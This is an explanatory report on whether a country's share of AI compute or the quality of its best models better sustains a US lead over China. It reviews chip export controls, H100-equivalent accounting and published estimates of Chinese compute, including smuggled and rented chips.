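# Compute share versus model quality as the basis of a lasting AI lead

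## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Compute share and model quality are two measures of a country's position in artificial intelligence (AI). Model quality is how capable a single AI model is. Compute is the capacity of AI chips to do calculations, and a country's compute share is the part of the world's AI compute that its firms own or can use. In 2025, Chinese companies, of which DeepSeek was the best known, released models close to the best American ones, but by estimates at the time, American firms still had five to ten times as much compute as Chinese firms. Several analysts thought compute was the better predictor of which country would stay ahead.

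Whether the claim is right matters for policy. Since 2022 the United States has limited the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. These export controls make most sense if a shortage of chips holds a country back, and they do much less if a lead rests on ideas and engineering talent instead.

### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. An ordinary processor does a few such calculations at a time, while AI chips do enormous quantities of them at once, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units from the US company Nvidia, which began by making chips for computer games. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory placed beside the processor. It determines how fast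 data reaches the processor, which sits idle when the memory is too slow.

Few companies can make such chips. The best come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to the group's scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, treats this dependence as the source of American leverage.

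Developers use compute in three ways. Training adjusts the model's numbers until its output improves, first on vast amounts of text and then, in newer models, by having the model attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Experiments are smaller runs that test researchers' ideas, many of which fail. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer or a piece of code. Training and inference overlap, because a model has to generate attempts before they can be rewarded, and a good deal of inference now takes place during training.

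Companies publish little about how they divide their chips, but the run that produces a famous model clearly uses only part of the total. Dario Amodei worked through the case of DeepSeek in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model at about $6 million. According to press reports that Amodei could not confirm, the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the chips last for years and the training run took about two months. If the chips last four years, two months of the whole fleet costs roughly $40 million, and the final run used about a seventh of that. This estimate is rough and its inputs are uncertain, but it explains how a company with far fewer chips than its rivals can still produce one very good model.

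### Two versions of the claim

In the first version of the claim, compute matters because it produces better models. A developer with more chips can train larger models for longer and test more ideas beforehand, so the country with most of the compute should end up with the best model. Compute share is therefore an early sign of model quality, and the two measures cannot show different leaders for long.

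In the second version, compute matters even when the models are equally good. Suppose two countries have the same model, but one has ten times as many chips. If both use the same fraction of their chips for inference, the country with more chips can run ten times as many copies and has ten times as many chips left for research.

Different evidence would refute each version. Years of Chinese parity in model quality on a much smaller stock of chips would refute the first version but not the second. The second would fail if the extra copies turned out to be worth little, or if something other than chips, such as electricity or paying customers, limited how many copies anyone ran. The versions also overlap over time, because research with spare chips should lead to better models later. Anyone who holds the second version because of research therefore has to regard equal model quality as temporary.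 There is a risk that writers who predicted better American models will switch to the second version if that prediction fails, instead of conceding that they were wrong.

In April 2025, Lennart Heim, who then led research on compute at the US policy institute RAND, forecast in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year. He argued from the start that the real American advantage lay in total compute, which determines how many AI "virtual employees" an economy can run. He compared compute to factory equipment, because a firm with few production lines can still build one flagship product but cannot build many products or sell them everywhere.

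The AI Futures Project draws on both versions. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The group's explanation for this gap in model quality is "In a word: compute". But much of its argument concerns research. It argues that once AI systems can do the work of researchers, talent becomes plentiful and the chips for testing ideas become the scarce input.

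Amodei, who runs the US developer Anthropic, holds the first version. He wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". Chips matter in his account because he expected the most powerful AI to require millions of them, and he thought well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many.

All of them want stricter enforcement of the controls, and Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek. Their estimates deserve the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

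### Measuring compute

Chips differ so much that a simple count of them means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak 8-bit calculation speed. (Eight-bit arithmetic stores each number in eight binary digits, a low precision that is enough for much AI work.) The conversion is:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

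Heim's estimate of Huawei's supply is an example of such a conversion. By his account, the Chinese company used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies, the individual pieces of silicon that go into a finished chip, from TSMC in breach of the controls. He estimated that these dies were equivalent to roughly 1 million H100s. Only the H100 figure can be usefully compared with American holdings.

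US regulators use a similar unit called "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. A rule of November 2026 sets a threshold at 12 million points on this measure. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. One H100 is therefore equal to about 16,000 points, or about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

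The measure treats the H100 and the H200 as equal, which is a weakness because the H200 has more memory and faster memory. Peak speed is a fair guide to training capacity but a poorer one to inference, where memory often limits speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under the controls. Amodei described it as less efficient for training and more efficient for producing output, so a count in H100e understates what a large stock of H20s can do for users.

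Peak speed also leaves out how well thousands of chips work together. Heim estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The two clusters could have the same H100e total, but the Huawei cluster would use more energy and would be harder to keep working on a single job. He thought no Chinese software or networking matched Nvidia's at the time.

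Every compute share also needs a label showing whether it counts the chips that a country's firms own or the chips they can use. The two differ because of remote access, which means renting chips located abroad through the cloud. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*, data centres multiplied in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power to train and run their models. A chip in one of those data centres may add to China's share by use, even though it adds nothing to its share by ownership.

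No single developer holds a country's entire share of compute. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. A country that pools its chips in one project can therefore come closer to the leading developer than its national share suggests.

### Measuring model quality

The most common way to measure model quality is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. An index combines many benchmarks into one number, so evaluators can compare models that were not given the same tests. Some evaluators prefer hard tasks that resemble real work, such as a programming job that would take a person several hours, and record how often a model completes them.

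All of these measures are imperfect. A benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models once they score near the top, and test questions sometimes end up in training data. An average also hides strengths and weaknesses. Amodei acknowledged that DeepSeek-V3 came close to leading American models on some important tasks, but said his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better at others, such as real-world coding. He relied partly on internal tests that outsiders could not check.

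Because scores are hard to interpret, analysts often translate them into a lag, the time a follower needs to reach the capability that the leader has already reached. The lag is usually measured against a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time. Amodei's judgment that DeepSeek-V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older concerned one existing model. The AI Futures Project's figure of three to six months comes from a scenario about the future, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A lag in months is easy to grasp, but six months matters much more when models are improving quickly than when they are barely improving.

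### What "durable" means

Amodei wrote that a temporary lead might become a "durable advantage", but did not define the term. A workable test is whether the lead survives copying, the rival's investment and the next generation of models.

A lead based only on model quality is hard to protect from copying. Developers learn from rivals' papers, from conversations with rivals' models and from researchers they hire away. The AI Futures Project credits this leakage with keeping the big companies within a year or so of one another. Rivals can't copy a stock of chips this way, and even someone who steals a finished model needs chips to run it at scale.

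A rival's investment is the harder test of whether a compute lead lasts, because a determined rival can build its own chip industry. The AI Futures Project thought that China might produce significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls stayed mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforced them strictly. A lead that ends when the rival's factories open is a head start rather than a lasting lead, though it may still have been worth having.

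New generations of models can upset a lead because the training method changes. When developers began to train models to reason step by step, Amodei observed, everyone was spending so little on the new stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore reach the front cheaply. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as spending rose. If he was right, a large stock of chips does little to protect a lead in the first months of a new method but protects it much more later. Chips also age, so whoever leads in compute has to keep buying them.

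### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

American policy on chips for China has tightened, loosened and tightened again, and any figure for Chinese compute has to be read against the rules in force at the time. The main steps are these:

- **October 2022.** The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia modifies existing chips slightly to stay within the limits and sells them as the A800 and H800.
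- **October 2023.** Washington widens the limits to catch chips of that kind, and brings in overseas companies with headquarters in China.
- **April 2025.** The Trump administration halts sales of the H20. It reverses the decision about three months later, as Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts.
- **December 2025 and January 2026.** President Trump announces on 8 December that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) begins to review applications case by case under a rule that, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), took effect on 15 January together with a 25% tariff.
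- **November 2026.** BIS extends the controls to remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the date the rule took effect.

The US approved more H200 exports to China than were delivered. A House of Representatives committee released records of licences for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Beijing, which wants Chinese firms to depend less on American technology, also restricted imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had received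 about 10,000 each.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The remote-access rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre worldwide that gives a company headquartered in China more than the 12 million points of computing power described above. A foreign data centre that already has such chips also needs authorisation if it later uses them to give such a company more than that amount, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that the White House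 economic adviser Kevin Hassett told CNN on 29 November that Washington would strengthen the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

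## How much of the world's AI compute the United States and China hold

Chinese firms held between 5% and 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to central estimates. The range is wide mainly because some estimates include smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, while others don't. Estimates of the American share range from 71% to 77%. Chip makers and cloud companies don't publish inventories, so researchers estimate these shares from lists of data centres, company accounts and customs records. Their figures for smuggled and rented chips also involve a good deal of guesswork.

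### How researchers count chips

The most direct way to estimate each country's share is to add up the capacity of publicly known clusters, which are large groups of linked chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., April 2025) did this and found about 75% of the listed capacity in the United States and 15% in China, but it estimated that its list covered only 10–20% of the world total. Chinese companies reveal little about their clusters, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), who charted cluster data through July 2025, advised treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds. American companies also leave some clusters undisclosed, so the ratio between the two countries could be wrong in either direction.

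The AI Futures Project gave the same split for 2024, with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Heim, who also worked on the cluster list, put the shares at 77% and 12%. These three estimates probably share some of their data, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent counts.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, money and data going into AI, starts from chip sales instead. Few chip makers disclose how many units they sell, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch estimates the numbers. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch divides reported revenue among the chip models on sale, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. AMD, for example, disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and analysts put the price of its main model at $10,000 to $15,000. For Google's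 own chips, Epoch works from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. For Amazon's, it starts from two campuses with about 1.3 million chips and infers a total of 2 to 3 million.

You and colleagues base their figures for Huawei on a combination of estimates from outside analysts, who disagree. Their best guess for 2025 is about 600,000 of the newer Ascend 910C chips and 200,000 of the older 910B, together worth 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department gave a much lower total of 200,000 Ascend chips. You and colleagues suspect the department counted only chips made entirely within China, which would leave out those made with dies Huawei obtained from TSMC. If the department's figure covered all Ascend chips, China's legally owned share would fall from a little over 5% to about 4%.

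According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100e. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, so the American share is at least that large, since other American owners are not included. The Chinese figure covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and it excludes smuggled chips. Chips that a Chinese firm rents are counted under the cloud company that owns them.

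A third approach uses customs records. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a database that tracks chips to the country where they end up and adds China's own production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The method works because most of the world's supply first crosses one border. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The shares are by location, not ownership, so a data centre that Oracle runs in Indonesia does not count towards the American share, even though its owner is American. If a Chinese firm rents that data centre, it adds nothing to China's share by either measure.

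China received about 18% of the world's AI chips, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. Its share of the compute was 10%, so the average chip in China had about half the peak speed of the average chip elsewhere. This is partly because China bought about 1.5 million H20s, each of which counts as only about 0.15 of an H100.

Smugglers and renters leave few records, so researchers use Monte Carlo simulation. They give each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, draw a value for each at random, calculate the total, and repeat this many thousands of times. They take the middle result as their estimate and the spread of results as its range. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, combined these simulations with sales figures and put China's total at 2.8 million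 H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This range reflects the analyst's own uncertainty, and it will be too narrow if the ranges chosen for the inputs were too narrow.

| Estimate | Method | US share | China share | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, for 2024 | Share stated in an essay | 75% | 15% | National total | Not itemised |
| Pilz and colleagues, April 2025 | Cluster list | 75% | 15% | Known AI supercomputers | 80–90% of world capacity |
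| Heim, 2025 | Stated share | 77% | 12% | National total | Not itemised |
| Epoch AI, owners, end of 2025 | Sales and earnings | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese firms own | Smuggled and rented chips, smaller Chinese makers |
| Epoch AI, imports, 2022 to mid-2026 | Customs records and production data | 72% | About 10% | Chips by final location, including Chinese-made ones | Chips rented abroad |
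| ChinaTalk, published April 2026 | Sales figures and simulation | Not estimated | About 14% (range 9–24%) | Chips that Chinese firms own, smuggle or rent | The smallest Chinese makers |

ChinaTalk gives its result in H100e, and the percentages in the last row come from dividing it by a world total of 20 million.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smugglers have to divert chips from the legal supply chain outside China and then sell them inside China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow separately at each stage.

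For the export end, Epoch AI collected cases of alleged chip diversion from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the H100e total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia hardware worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported, a gap that Epoch AI converts to about 111,000 H100e. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth of the Supermicro servers reached China. In its simulation, Epoch AI let the Supermicro figure fall by as much as half and the Megaspeed figure fall as low as zero.

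It then assumed that journalists and investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate from this end was 530,000 H100e.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock banned chips. For that year, Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting estimate had a median of 700,000 H100e and an upper limit of 2.3 million. The range is wide because multiplying two very uncertain numbers gives an even more uncertain result.

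The published estimate combines the two results and gives more weight to the export side. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the random draws raises the median and narrows the range. The estimate depends more on the assumed share of smuggling that investigators catch than on any single case, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it cannot tell from the evidence whether that share is 10% or 80%.

Other estimates are lower but fall within the same range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk built on that work and estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. Its median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 solely because the Supermicro case became public. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because it assumes that more of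 the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell family. Epoch AI also borrowed from CNAS's model, so the three estimates are not independent.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of those servers may also appear in the indictments. The mismatch makes it hard to argue that smuggling is trivial, but it covers only one route and doesn't show the total.

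### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in the ChinaTalk total. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median estimate of about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The analyst started from overseas clusters with known or suspected Chinese tenants. The biggest, in Johor, Malaysia, involves Oracle and ByteDance, TikTok's owner. He added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, using tender documents and other reports, then applied a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. He also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would tell him.

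The rental market has enough chips for the figure to be possible. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 20 million H100e that the big chip designers had sold and subtracts chips sold to China, chips owned by companies with no cloud business, and chips that serve American frontier developers. About 11 million remain, so Chinese firms would need to rent less than a tenth of them.

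Later evidence suggests that 1 million rented H100e was too high for the end of 2025. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model to estimate that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's supply, down from more than a third in the April estimate. The new estimate includes about 1.2 million H100e in rented clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk also says that China's entire rented pool is roughly equal to 1.12 million H200s, each of which counts as one H100e. The sites in Malaysia and Indonesia with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, and subtracting these from 1.2 million leaves about 500,000 at the start of the year. This is a crude calculation, because some of the new capacity may have gone to other tenants, but it would lower China's share at the end of 2025 from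 14% to about 11%.

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, also put rented compute at about 1 million H100e in 2026, out of a Chinese total of 4.6 million. It forecast 2.8 million out of 8.8 million for 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The forecast predates the November rule on remote access. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has since cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. ByteDance and Alibaba had wanted the 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but US officials returned the applications without acting on them.

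A rented chip may also be more useful to a Chinese developer than its H100e value suggests. In April, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese firms could use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader replied that delay was no real barrier and that limits on exporting Chinese users' data mattered more. By November, ChinaTalk itself estimated that rented chips supplied a third of the compute China could use to train frontier models, and noted that they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. It also cited an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Chinese firms can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

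### Why the estimates range from 5% to 14%

Estimates of China's share differ mostly because they count different chips. Of the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI's ownership count gives China about 1.1 million, or between 5% and 6%. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips brings China's total to about 1.8 million, or 9%. Adding the roughly one million chips that ChinaTalk thought Chinese firms were renting brings it to 2.8 million, or 14%. The world total doesn't change because Nvidia's sales already include the smuggled and rented chips.

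ChinaTalk reaches the same 2.8 million with a slightly different sum:

- 460,000 H100e of legal imports
- 904,000 of Chinese-made chips
- 452,000 of smuggled chips
- 1,026,000 of rented chips

ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese-made chips includes about 200,000 H100e from makers that Epoch AI's ownership count left out, such as Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Its smuggling figure is about 200,000 lower than Epoch AI's, so the two differences cancel out. ChinaTalk also took most of its import and Huawei figures from Epoch AI, so the matching totals are weaker evidence than they would be if the estimates were independent.

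The customs count is also consistent with the other estimates. Chips inside China should include the 1.1 million from Epoch AI's ownership count, the 660,000 smuggled chips and the 200,000 from smaller makers. These add up to just under 2 million, or about 10% of the world total, the same as in the customs records. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the customs figure runs to mid-2026 and it is unclear how many smuggled chips the records include.

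The ratio of American to Chinese compute depends heavily on what is counted. The five American hyperscalers own about 13 times as much compute as Chinese firms own legally. Adding smuggled chips to the Chinese total lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1, and adding rented chips lowers it to about 5 to 1. Including smaller American owners would raise all three ratios. Some of the rented chips belong to American companies, so a ratio based on the chips each country uses would be lower than 5 to 1. The Institute for Progress gives a 16-fold American advantage, but it covers only training compute and so isn't comparable with the other ratios.

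The true Chinese figure could differ considerably from these central estimates. At the top of ChinaTalk's range, Chinese firms together could use 24% of the world's AI compute. Even then, the five hyperscalers would own about three times as much.

### Whether China's share rose or fell from 2022 to 2025

China's share of legally owned chips fell, according to Epoch AI's description of its ownership series. Export controls stopped sales of one Nvidia chip after another, and Huawei could not make up the difference while American companies were buying at record speed. The compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Recent purchases therefore make up most of the total, and a country that misses a year of buying soon loses share.

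The customs series is also consistent with a falling Chinese share. According to Banyan Hill, the United States received 60–63% of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. These figures don't prove that China's share fell, because the shares of other countries could have fallen instead.

China's stock still grew in absolute terms. Huawei's output rose from about 180,000 H100e in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute rose from 159,000 H100e to 480,000 over the same period, nearly matching Huawei's 2025 output. This threefold increase outpaced the growth of world sales. The share of compute that Chinese firms could use therefore probably fell less than the share they owned legally, and it may not have fallen at all by the end of 2025.

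The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for the end of 2025 and the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million for 2026 are comparable, China's supply grew only about 1.6-fold. If the 2.8 million figure was too high, as ChinaTalk's later work suggests, China's supply grew faster than that.

### The official Chinese total

China publishes its own totals, but in units that are hard to convert to H100e. According to a reader's comment beneath ChinaTalk's estimate, a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. The comment doesn't give the numerical precision of those calculations. An H100 performs about 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and about 1 petaflop with 16-bit numbers, so the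 official total equals about 800,000 H100e if the calculations are 8-bit and about 1.6 million if they are 16-bit.

The 16-bit reading is more plausible because the 8-bit reading would put the official total below the 1.1 million H100e that Epoch AI counts from legal sales alone. The 16-bit total of 1.6 million is between Epoch AI's estimates with and without smuggled chips, about where a count of hardware in mainland data centres should fall.

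Other Chinese figures don't quite match this one. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur projected 2,576.5 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops) for 2026, up 87.9% on the year. That implies about 1,370 exaflops for 2025, 14% less than the speech gave. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* reports that Liu Wenqiang, vice-president of the China Center for Information Industry Development, gave 2,592 exaflops for the end of September 2026, up 146% on the year. That implies about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025, so China would have had to increase its capacity by half in three months to reach the total in the speech.

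These sources probably define AI compute differently. Growth of 146% would mean that China nearly kept pace with the world's stock in 2026, while growth of 88% would mean that it fell well behind.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Peak speed does not measure memory or the links between chips, so Epoch AI built a separate index for "agentic" inference, in which a model works through long tasks and must keep a lot of text in memory. On this index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The newest Nvidia chips account for the difference. One GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200 on the index, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from a Russian technology site.

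When Epoch AI tested that index with the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. H100e is a problem for estimating national shares because it understates both the H20s that China bought in large numbers and the newest Nvidia systems, most of which went to American buyers.

The figures for Huawei are even less reliable. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is about double the 16-bit speed. Published 16-bit speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, depending on the version. According to ChinaTalk, outsiders have not tested how closely Huawei's chips and software match their specifications. Nvidia also won't service smuggled chips, which is a problem because large clusters need regular repairs.

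Peak speed also doesn't show how many chips are in use. ChinaTalk's analyst tried to check his first estimate by working backwards from demand. He added up the chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services that run in China and concluded that they needed 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He assumed that chips in service work at 55% of capacity, which raised the requirement to 431,000, and added 128,000 for training, for a total of about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, which implied a total fleet of 2.8 million H100e.

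The last assumption produces the match with the supply estimate. His own range for that percentage was 10–30%, which would give anything from 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e. He had also already allowed for idle time when he divided by 55%. The exercise shows that known Chinese services could run on far fewer than 2.8 million H100e, but it is poor evidence that China has that many.

Finally, a sold chip may not be running. Some chips have worn out, and ChinaTalk makes no deduction for them. Others have not been installed yet. Nvidia and its competitors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and Epoch AI notes that installation can then take weeks or months. Because sales have been growing so fast, chips waiting for installation make up a large part of the total, and most of them belong to the biggest recent buyers. Sales counts therefore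 probably overstate the American lead in working chips a little.

Export licences are a worse guide to China's compute than sales, because the United States approved more chips for China than suppliers delivered. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Counting every approved chip as delivered would add nearly 0.9 million H100e to China's stock, or about four-fifths of the compute its firms legally owned at the end of 2025.

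## How a compute advantage becomes a lead in trained models

A single developer trains a model on the chips it owns or rents. National compute ratios of 5 to 1 or 13 to 1 therefore affect model quality only if the leading American project has more chips than the leading Chinese one. The gap between two projects can be much smaller than the gap between their countries.

### How many chips each developer has

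Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
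| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These figures count the chips each company uses rather than owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, but much of that served cloud customers and recommendation systems, so DeepMind may have had less compute than OpenAI.

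OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into H100 equivalents (H100e) and found that computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter from May 2026, compared this estimate with one based on press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and the two roughly match. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wider because Epoch AI had to guess how their parent companies divide their chips.

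By these estimates, OpenAI used about 60% more compute than the 1.1 million H100e that all Chinese firms legally owned. Smuggled chips bring the Chinese total to 1.8 million, about level with OpenAI. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites a similar estimate, that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Rented chips bring China's total to as much as 2.8 million, less than half of what the five American developers used together.

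Chinese developers also have to share that total. The AI Futures Project earlier estimated that DeepSeek had about 1% of the world's compute. If it still had that share at the end of 2025, it had 160,000 to 200,000 H100e, about a tenth as much as OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. ByteDance and Alibaba are much richer than these three Chinese companies, so the gap is probably less than tenfold for them.

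American compute is also split among many users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together used less than half. But the leading developers' shares are probably rising. OpenAI has quadrupled its compute each year while the world total has roughly tripled. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e.

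### Whether China could catch up by pooling its chips

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and moves two-thirds of it, or 10% of the world total, into a single national project, starting in 2026 and nearly finishing by 2027. American compute stays divided among companies, but the largest American project grows to 15–20% of the world total. That project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, even though the United States has five times as much as China overall.

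The group called its assumptions conservative because, in the scenario, China centralises almost everything, while the United States centralises almost nothing and enforces its export controls poorly. The 15% starting point also favours China, since central estimates for the end of 2025 range from 5% to 14%. If China had 10% and pooled two-thirds of it, the American project would have 2 to 3 times as much compute as the Chinese one. The forecast for the American side looks about right, since OpenAI's share will rise to between 13% and 20% if it quadruples its compute again in 2026 while the world total triples.

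The available evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese developers were still competing rather than pooling resources. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin wrote that Chinese laboratories compete with each other far more than they coordinate. He also wrote that Z.ai earns most of its revenue by installing models on clients' own machines, while MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad. The American licences for H200 chips also named separate buyers, such as Tencent and Alibaba.

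This evidence can't rule out a secret project. Graylin noted that the Chinese state can direct these companies when it sees a critical national interest, and that it had already pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. But a project that took two-thirds of the country's compute would leave commercial services very short of chips, and customers would probably notice.

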